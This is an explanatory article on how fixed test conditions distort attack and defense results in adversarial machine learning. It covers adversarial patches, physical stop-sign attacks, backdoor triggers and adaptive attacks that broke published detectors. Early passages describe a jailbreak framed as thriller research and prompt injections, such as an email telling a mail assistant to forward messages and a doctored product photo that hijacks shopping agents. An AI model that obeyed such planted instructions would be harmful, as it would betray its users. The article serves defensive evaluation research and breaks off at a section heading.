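# How static test conditions inflate attack and defense results in AI security research

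## What a security test holds fixed

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. Much of its evidence comes from tests in which researchers run an attack against a system many times and measure how often it achieves the attacker's goal. This share is called the attack success rate (ASR). A filter that lowers an attack's ASR from 80% to 2% looks strong, and a new attack that reaches 90% looks like a serious threat.

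Every security test fixes some things that vary in ordinary use. Testers may fix the attacker by taking attacks from a list compiled before the defense existed, which makes defenses look stronger than they are. They may also fix the scene by showing the attack at the same spot on the same screen every time, which makes attacks look stronger than they are.

### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, mentions work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change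 could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers call this transfer: an attack succeeds on a model, task or scene other than the one its maker optimized it on. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a picture's pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label.

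An adversarial patch is a small region, optimized to mislead a vision model, that an attacker places in a scene without trying to hide it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, which a classifier labeled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the same classifier labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

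Language models brought other attacks, including jailbreaks. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. In one example from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), the user presents a request for hazardous instructions as research for a spy thriller.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The attacker plants instructions in content that an AI agent (a program that lets a model take actions with software tools) will read during someone else's task. An email might contain text telling the recipient's mail assistant to forward other messages to the attacker. A GUI agent operates websites or programs by reading the screen and clicking or typing, so an attacker can target it with pictures as well as text. *Environmental Injection Attacks against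 GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious seller on a shopping site who uploads a doctored product photo, called a trigger, to make other people's agents click through to a promotional page.

### Threat models and success rates

That seller also illustrates a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. The seller wants a click, can upload images, and cannot edit the site's code or see what the agent's user asked for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker without limits could flip bits in the model's weights. People who try to break a defense must also stay within its threat model. If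 the designers claim protection against changes up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute their claim.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is usually classed as white-box or black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients (which show how small changes to an input would change the output), while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs.

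An ASR has meaning only relative to what the test holds fixed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a team that tests two jailbreak methods on the same system and gets 65% for one and 40% for the other. The higher figure does not by itself show that the first method is better, because each figure estimates an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers draw, under what conditions they attack, and how they combine repeated tries. In medicine, the researchers point out, no reasonable researcher would compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, yet they find such mismatches common in jailbreak research.

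### What testers can freeze

Most obviously, a security test can hold the attack fixed. Testers choose a static attack before the test and do not change it in response to the defense, whereas an adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Nasr and colleagues describe it as common practice to test language-model defenses with a fixed set of known malicious prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they were published.

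Testers can also keep the attack's position and surroundings fixed. When Zhang and colleagues searched for "Apple" on the Chinese retail site JD.com in two separate sessions, the same product image appeared in different places, among different products and banners. Ranking, recommendations and advertisements all change what appears on the page and where, and the person who uploaded the image controls none of them.

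The user's task is an easily overlooked condition that a test can hold fixed. Someone who plants text or a picture on a page usually doesn't know what the agent's user will ask for, so a test with a single user instruction may give the attacker information that a real one would lack. A test can also hold the model fixed, but an attack that works on the model used to develop it may not transfer to the one the victim runs. For this reason, Brown and colleagues included a test in which they optimized a patch on four image classifiers and measured it on a fifth.

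The last fixed condition is the attack budget, which is the number of queries, computing time, human effort or attempts that the test attacker gets. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. If an attack works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. On computing time, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues extend this to a defense that takes a cluster of graphics processors a day to break, but they accept that a defense is real if breaking it requires more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption.

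### The maximum and the expectation

All six conditions fit into one expression. For a defended system *d*, the quantity of interest is

$$V(d) = \max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\, s(d, a, c) \,\big]$$

Here *A* is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, including its limits on budget. *C* is the range of conditions met in use, each weighted by how often it occurs. These conditions are positions, surroundings and tasks, as well as models when the attacker cannot tell which one the victim runs. The term *s* is the probability that attack *a* reaches the attacker's goal under conditions *c*. The expectation 𝔼 averages over conditions, and the maximum selects the attack with the best average. *V* is therefore the ASR of the best permitted attack under real conditions.

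A static defense test leaves out the maximum over attacks. The testers average over conditions, but only for an attack they chose beforehand. That attack can do no better than the best one, so the result cannot exceed *V*. A static attack test leaves out the expectation over conditions, because the testers look for the best attack in one scene and report how well it does there. The result could be too low if that scene is unusually hard, but its average over the scenes they might have picked cannot fall below *V*.

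A filter that blocks every message has a *V* of zero but is useless, so a test of a defended agent should also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defense in place.

Two invented cases show how large the errors can get. Suppose a shopping site displays a seller's image in one of ten screen slots, all equally likely, and the seller has tuned the image for one of them. In that slot it hijacks a GUI agent 90% of the time, and in each of the other nine 2% of the time. Its expected ASR is

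$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 10.8\%$$

A tester who always puts the image in the slot where it works best measures a 90% success rate, more than eight times what the seller would get on the live site. Testing in a fixed slot can also rank attacks wrongly. Another image that works 40% of the time in every slot would score 50 points lower than the first in the fixed-slot test but succeed nearly four times as often on the live site.

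Suppose a company tests its agent's input filter on 100 stock attack strings. The filter stops 99, and the other gets through by a fluke that resending it would not repeat, so the measured ASR is 1%. Someone then studies the filter and rewrites one string until it passes 60% of the time. If every string that passes hijacks the agent, *V* is at least 60%, because this attacker has no reason to send anything else. Adding the rewritten string to the collection and averaging again would hardly help the company, since the ASR would rise only to about 1.6%. Results should be averaged over conditions, which nobody chooses to suit the attacker, but not over attacks, which the attacker picks.

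The order of the two operations matters as well, and the literature uses both orders. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss of an image classifier *f* as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the size of the error, and *x'* any altered picture within a distance ε of the original. The maximum stands inside the expectation because this attacker sees each picture first and tailors a change to it. Brown and colleagues put the maximum outside. They looked for a single patch with the highest average score over random images, locations, rotations and sizes, since whoever prints a sticker may not know where it will end up.

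In the slot example, a seller who could see the slot before choosing the image, and had one tuned for each slot, would succeed 90% of the time instead of 10.8%. The formula for *V* covers both cases if *a* stands for a strategy, which can vary with the conditions if the attacker sees them in advance and must otherwise be a single input. A test in a fixed scene implicitly gives the attacker this foresight, even if the threat model does not.

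### Why the two errors are not symmetrical

Correcting an inflated attack result is fairly routine. The tester reruns the attack in a sample of the scenes found in real use and averages the results. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is not a reliable way to find the worst case. In their example, a system fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while an adversary who searches for one may find it.

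*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states the problem formally. In ordinary machine learning, the error on held-out test data is an unbiased estimate of the error to expect in use, but the error measured against one chosen attacker is biased downwards and gives only a lower bound on the true worst case. The paper calls this gap the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. A model can score well because few harmful inputs exist or because the attacker cannot find them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

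An attack that works 40% of the time under realistic conditions shows that *V* is at least 40%, but a failed attack doesn't show that *V* is low, because *V* is the maximum over every permitted attack and somebody may build a better one. When the tuned image drops from 90% to 10.8%, the tester learns something about that image but very little about the agent's safety. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because defenders have to show that no attack succeeds. A mathematical proof can do that, but the proofs available when they wrote generally covered only a specific set of inputs.

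Early adversarial images often stopped working when the camera angle or lighting changed, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) then optimized over a range of viewpoints at once and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from most angles. Zhang and colleagues report the same sequence for GUI agents, where older triggers failed almost completely on changing pages and a new one then succeeded. Dropping the maximum has also made some defenses look stronger than they were. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published language-model defenses, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations.

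### The enemy knows the system

Researchers who consider the maximum too harsh, because real attackers are often lazy, poor or badly informed, should state those limits in the threat model, where readers can see and dispute them. Some attackers do have such limits, and Carlini and colleagues concede that few people have a financial motive to make a self-driving car misread a sign, a standard example in the field. But these limits do not justify testing with whatever attack is at hand.

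Whatever other limits they place on an attacker, security engineers assume the attacker knows how the defense works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern reading is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". An army can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked design is very expensive.

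Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a machine learning defense should hold against an attacker who knows how it works. The defense may still rely on a secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn separately for each input can meet that standard, but adding the same random vector to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, since it must also withstand unforeseen attacks.

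In the formula, the principle means that the defender chooses *d* first and the attacker then picks the best *a* against it. A list of stock strings reverses that order, because every *a* on it was chosen before *d* existed.

The principle covers the system's design but not the circumstances of each use. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the seller has white-box access to the model behind the GUI agent and knows roughly how the page is laid out, but cannot predict which slot the image will land in or what will appear next to it.

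## 2017 to 2025: image attacks when the position or viewpoint changes

### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, by Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois, argued that altered road signs were little threat to self-driving cars, because a moving car films each sign from many distances and angles. The researchers tested YOLO, a widely used object detector. A detector locates and labels each object in a picture, while a classifier gives the whole picture one label. They altered 100 closely cropped photos of stop signs by three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the printouts. From half a meter, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the method that worked best at that range. From 1.5 meters it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference. When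 the researchers fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it, the altered signs rarely fooled the detector.

The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 meters YOLO missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Distance also didn't always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues altered some signs to fool a classifier instead of the detector, and one batch of these reduced detection more from farther away. At 1.5 meters YOLO found 7% of the signs in that batch, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones, probably because the patterns were coarser and remained visible when the signs appeared small in the image.

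More importantly, none of the three methods took distance into account. In terms of the formula for *V*, Lu and colleagues averaged over viewing conditions but did not search for the attack with the best average. They asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions and wrote that, if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

An answer came within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier mistook an altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 brought back the label "tabby cat". Athalye then optimized the alteration over many randomly rescaled copies of the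 picture, and the wrong label persisted at every scale in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimization made the wrong label persist under those changes too.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues turned this into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary attack starts from a picture *x* and looks for a nearby picture *x'* to which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label *y\** with the highest probability:

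$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y^* \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \epsilon$$

The trouble is that the classifier never receives *x'*. It receives *t(x')*, where *t* stands for whatever the camera angle, distance and lighting do to the picture on the way. The attacker cannot know *t* in advance but can write down a distribution *T* of plausible transformations and maximize the average over it, 𝔼[log P(y\* | t(x'))]. The limit on the size of the change needs the same treatment, since what counts is how different the object looks once photographed. Athalye and colleagues therefore replace the distance between *x'* and *x* with the expected distance between *t(x')* and *t(x)*. Finally, they turn the limit into a penalty with a weight λ, which makes the problem easier to solve:

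$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *d* measures distance in a color space designed to match human perception. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so at each step the program draws a batch of random transformations, works out how *x'* should change for each one, and averages the results. For a solid object, *x* is the pattern on its surface and *t* renders the object in some pose. Once the pose is fixed, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

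EOT is the maximum outside the expectation, as in *V*, with a log-probability in place of the success rate.

In simulation, the classifier assigned the attacker's label in an average of 96.4% of random views for 1,000 flat images made this way, and 83.4% for 200 textured 3D models. Athalye and colleagues then printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photos, gave it another wrong label in 16 and correctly labeled it in 2. It labeled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photos, gave it another wrong label in 31 and correctly labeled it in 10.

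These results refuted the general claim that a changing viewpoint defeats adversarial examples, but they did less to settle whether it does so for stop signs. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside *T*. The turtle was optimized over camera distances of only 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, while the two distances in the Illinois experiment differed by a factor of three. Widening *T* generally requires a more visible alteration. The turtle also fooled a classifier, whereas a car needs a detector.

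### Fooling a detector

Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs that fooled road-sign classifiers from a range of distances and angles, including from a moving car. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's group explained that Evtimov's group had cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which probably removed most of the effect of distance and angle. The original test therefore had a hidden fixed condition, because the classifier's input barely changed as the camera moved. A detector's boxes are seldom centered cleanly on the object, so a pattern also has to survive being shifted inside the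 box.

Two months later, three of the same four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), fooled a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimized three patterns over frames from videos of real stop signs. When the patterns were pasted digitally into video frames, Faster R-CNN found the three signs in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. The patterns were much less effective when printed. The detector found two of the printed signs about as often as a real sign standing nearby. Only the third, whose pattern was far more garish, made a clear difference, with detections in 78 of 209 frames against 151 of 205 for the real sign. Most of those 78 detections came at close range, where Faster R-CNN found the sign in 56 of 69 frames, compared with 22 of 140 at far and medium distances, so an approaching car would have missed the sign at first but recognized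 it up close.

EOT closed much of the remaining gap. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied it to Faster R-CNN, changing only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the word. They placed each of three altered signs beside a real one in a parking lot and filmed while driving slowly toward the pair. Over the three drives, the detector recognized the altered sign in one of 1,217 frames and the real sign in all of them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) similarly extended the method behind Evtimov's signs, whose patterns had not been enough to fool detectors. The new patterns could make a detector miss a stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers could make it detect stop signs where there were none.

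ShapeShifter answered the question from July 2017 by showing that a pattern can work under most viewing conditions, at least for an attacker who has the detector's weights and accepts a conspicuous sign. Its failures came under conditions that its optimization had left out. In indoor photos taken at 60 degrees, an angle that Chen and colleagues had not simulated, the detector recognized all three signs. The attack also mostly failed against other detectors. Chen and colleagues tried seven of them on the sign with no particular target label. Six found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photos, and the seventh found one in 12.

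### Patches that can land anywhere

The training of an adversarial patch averages over pictures as well as transformations. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, give the objective as

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D,\; t \sim T}\Big[J\big(h(A(\delta, x, t)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where δ is the patch, *x* a picture from a collection *D*, *y* the correct answer for it, *h* the model and *J* its error. The function *A* pastes the patch into the picture with a position, size and rotation given by *t*. At each training step the program draws some pictures and placements, pastes the patch in, and adjusts its pixels to raise the average error. If *t* never varies, the patch has no reason to work anywhere else.

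In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained patches to make every object in a picture vanish from YOLOv3's output. The patches covered about 6% of the picture and did not have to touch the objects. They measured success as the average share of objects that disappeared compared with the same picture carrying a plain white patch, so that merely covering an object did not count. A patch trained at the center of the picture scored 95% when tested there, but only about 18% when shifted by as little as one pixel. Patches trained at random positions scored 72.1%, and 73.5% when the position also varied among the pictures within each training batch.

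These results are a real example of the wrong ranking illustrated earlier with the invented shopping site. Testing only at the center would put the patch trained in a fixed position more than 20 points ahead, but the patch trained with random placement does about four times as well once the position varies. Random placement increased training time only from 31 hours to 36.

Position was only one of the conditions that could vary. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed the patches, no objects vanished. They then trained with random changes in color, brightness, size and rotation, and report 56.1% for random placement. The paper gives this figure under its real-world experiments but describes the runs in terms of its 10,000-image dataset, so it is unclear whether the 56.1% comes from photographs of printed patches.

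Schack and colleagues compared printed and digital patches more directly, using one indoor scene with seven objects, including a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They measured the detector's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the attack works better. Geometric changes had similar effects in both settings, though the digital patch was stronger throughout. In both, the patch still worked when rotated up to about 40 degrees around two axes but lost its effect beyond about 20 degrees around the third, even though its training had included rotations.

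Brightening the scene digitally did not weaken the patch, but brightening the room until the camera overexposed made the printed patch useless. Under some colored lamps, the printed patch also failed while the digital one kept working. The paper's headline gap of 64% comes from one of these settings, where the detector scored 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 on a digital imitation. This figure shouldn't be read as the typical loss from printing, because it reflects a single lamp setting in one room, and the network that chose the imitation's colors had only 23 training images and matched the real light poorly. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a digital test with random brightness and color may miss how real light affects a printed patch.

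### What one fixed location hides

A fixed position can also make a patch look weaker than it is. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) describes building a dataset called PatchMap by pasting ten existing patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos. That would require about 19 billion placements. The paper reports roughly 110 million, so the first release can cover only a small part of the grid and is not "exhaustive".

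Kimhi and colleagues measured how often a patch covering about 5% of a picture made the classifier ResNet-50 mislabel pictures it otherwise got right. The patch succeeded 32% of the time at the best of four preset positions near the center, 39% at random positions, and 46% when a separate program that outlines objects chose the position without access to the classifier. For 84% of the pictures, the patch worked in at least one position on a grid.

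Here the fixed-location test gave the lowest figure because nobody had optimized these patches for the location the testers used. A fixed location inflates the result when the attacker has optimized for it, as in Pavlitskaya's experiment. Otherwise, the error can go either way. The 84% assumes an attacker who can try thousands of positions on each picture and keep the best, so it averages the best result for each picture. The 39% is closer to what an attacker would get by sticking a patch on a wall and leaving.

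Some of these errors may have little to do with the patch's pattern. Any wrong label counted as a success, and a plain gray square over a small object might also cause a wrong label. A white-patch comparison like Pavlitskaya's would have helped show how much the pattern mattered, especially for the 84% result.

### Backdoor triggers that move

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small trigger, such as a patch in one corner, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a label they choose. The trained model behaves normally unless a picture contains the trigger.

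Most early experiments used the same trigger in training and in testing. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack (2020)* reports that backdoors are sensitive to any difference between the training and testing triggers. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World (2021)* reports that even a slight change in the trigger's location or appearance may sharply reduce success. A printed trigger in front of a camera rarely appears at the same pixels twice, so tests with a static trigger make the attack look more practical than it is.

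The same sensitivity suggests a simple defense, which is to flip or rescale each picture before classifying it. This moves any trigger in the picture, so the defender does not need to know where the trigger is or whether there is one.

Attackers can counter this just as simply by applying random transformations to the poisoned pictures before training. The model then learns to respond to the trigger in many positions and sizes, so it will probably still respond after a flip or rescaling. This is similar to EOT, except that training adjusts the model's weights and EOT adjusts the picture's pixels. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* reports that backdoors strengthened in this way could still succeed in the physical world where standard ones fail. A defender who had tested flipping only against static triggers would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

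### Tests on real cars

All of these experiments used models that researchers could download. A car's sign reader is closed and is part of a larger system that decides what to do with each detection. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs (2019)* reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. For years, each test on commercial cars covered only one car model.

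Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands. They rebuilt three published attacks designed to hide a sign, optimized each on two open detectors, and drove the cars toward altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop parking deck. Because not every car reads both signs, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and open detector, running each three times. The attack worked in every run for two combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

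The 6.67% is an average over attacks as well as cars, and a real attacker would use only the best attack. Both successes were against stop signs on the same car. Only two of the cars read stop signs, so each successful attack fooled one car out of two, which is close to the original papers' average. On speed-limit signs, none of the 18 combinations worked. With so few cars, none of these rates is precise, but the pattern is more useful than the overall average because it suggests that an attack may be completely reliable for someone who knows which car is coming and unreliable for someone who doesn't. The test conditions were also fixed, with every run at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon.

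Wang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a design feature that earlier tests had ignored, in which a car stores a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position. They showed each of four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still registered the sign. On such cars, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach, while an attack that plants a fake one needs to succeed only once.

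To model this, they divide the approach into *n* stretches and write *fᵢ* for the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works. If a car needs *t* seconds to store a sign, then an approach of length *d* at speed *v* gives it *m = d/(vt)* chances. The success rates for hiding a sign and for making one appear are then

$$\text{Hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{Appear} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,m/n}$$

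Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five frames, independently of the others. Hiding an object in all five frames succeeds 3% of the time, while making a false object appear in at least one succeeds 97% of the time. A conventional test would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

The formula lowers every result when applied to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks. These are RP2, the method used for Evtimov's signs, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022).

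| Hiding attack | Known model, average over frames | Known model, with sign storage | Other models, average over frames | Other models, with sign storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the model it was made for, RP2 worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, and one such weak stretch is enough for a car to detect the sign. Lu and colleagues were right in 2017 that a car sees a sign many times. They imagined a majority vote over frames, but hiding a sign is even harder if the car stores it after a brief detection.

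The modeled figures are rough, however. Multiplying the rates treats each chance as independent, but the same sticker in the same light will tend to succeed or fail together in neighboring stretches, so the formula probably makes hiding look harder than it is. The figures also depend heavily on *t*. The parked-car test established only that one second is long enough, and Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For RP2 on its own model at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% at 1 second and almost zero at 0.05 seconds. Even the one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, so ordinary failure to transfer must explain some of the result.

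*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research (2018)* raises an older objection to this whole line of work. An attacker who wants a stop sign to vanish can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both take less expertise than an optimized sticker and work from any angle and on any make of car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The objection seems right for attacks that hide a sign, and it makes the low success rates on commercial cars less important than they look, whichever side of the argument they are used to support.

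It applies less well to signs that appear from nowhere, especially when people would not recognize them as signs. SIB's hiding attack looks stronger than its appearing attack when measured frame by frame. The order reverses once Wang and colleagues account for storage. On models other than the one the attack was made for, hiding then succeeds 12.4% of the time and appearing 64.2%. They tested only hiding on the four cars.

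## 2017 to 2020: image defenses when the attacker adapts

Researchers tested many early defenses for image classifiers only against static attacks. In three re-evaluations, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, researchers ran new attacks on 32 defenses. Thirty were weaker than their designers had reported, most of them far weaker. The two that matched their reported results were both forms of adversarial training, which adds images altered by an attack to the training data.

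The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Besides ImageNet, most experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may typically change each color value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change people hardly notice.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 no defense had labeled adversarial examples correctly, so designers turned to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first did not know a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, including its weights, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy.

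Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner gave this attacker an iterative attack stronger than those in several of the original papers. One of the six detectors, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

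The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network *G* with an extra label, "adversarial". If *Z(x)* holds the classifier's scores for its *N* ordinary labels, and the detector's score *D(x)* is positive when it finds a picture suspicious, the extra label gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_{j} Z(x)_j$$

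*G* chooses the extra label exactly when the detector flags the input. Any attack that gets *G* to choose a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. One detector had caught 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. Attacking *G* evaded that detector every time, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

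The merged attack failed against a detector based on dropout, which runs the classifier 30 times with random units switched off and rejects pictures on which the outputs disagree. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that the defense withstands an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the attack's objective, which mixed quantities of such different magnitudes that the optimizer could not balance them. They replaced it with a sum of ordinary objectives over several copies of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but they were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only one of the ten defenses they did not completely break.

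Another detector worked because of a quirk in its test data. The borders of MNIST images are almost always black, and the detector was picking up faint marks that standard attacks leave there. An attacker can avoid making those marks. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, the detector could not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

### How a defense can blind an optimizer

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as secure against white-box attackers, but without mathematical proof. Seven seemed strong because of gradient masking, which leaves an attacker's optimizer without a useful gradient. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

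Most white-box attacks on images are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big)\Big)$$

The program computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the error *L*. It then moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the error and uses Proj to keep the picture within the permitted distance of the original. If the gradient is zero or points in the wrong direction, the search fails, even when there are pictures well within that distance that the model would misclassify.

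Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how this happens. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones and four zeros. Such a small change has no effect on the network, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a change to 0.71 turns a seventh digit into a one, and enough of these flips can still change the label. The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work, so they wrote their own attack for encoded pictures. Against that attack, the model's robust accuracy was 50%, or 80% with adversarial training.

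Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around the encoding with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass turns the image into an output, and the backward pass works from the output back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's slope. If one layer has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero. The method runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the defense's slope with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

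The simplest case is a defense that cleans a picture with some function *g* before passing it to a classifier *f*. The cleaned picture has to look much like the original, so *g(x)* ≈ *x*, and the attacker can treat the slope of *g* as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the undefended classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes works much less well or not at all, presumably because the attack then targets a different model from the one in use.

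This method reduced the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to 0%. For thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, it reduced robust accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached alone.

Gradient masking often leaves signs, because it makes stronger attackers do worse than weaker ones. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so it should never do worse. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none, the defense is probably masking its gradients. The thermometer paper reported such a sign, since adversarial images made for a different model cut robust accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%.

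### Averaging out a defense's randomness

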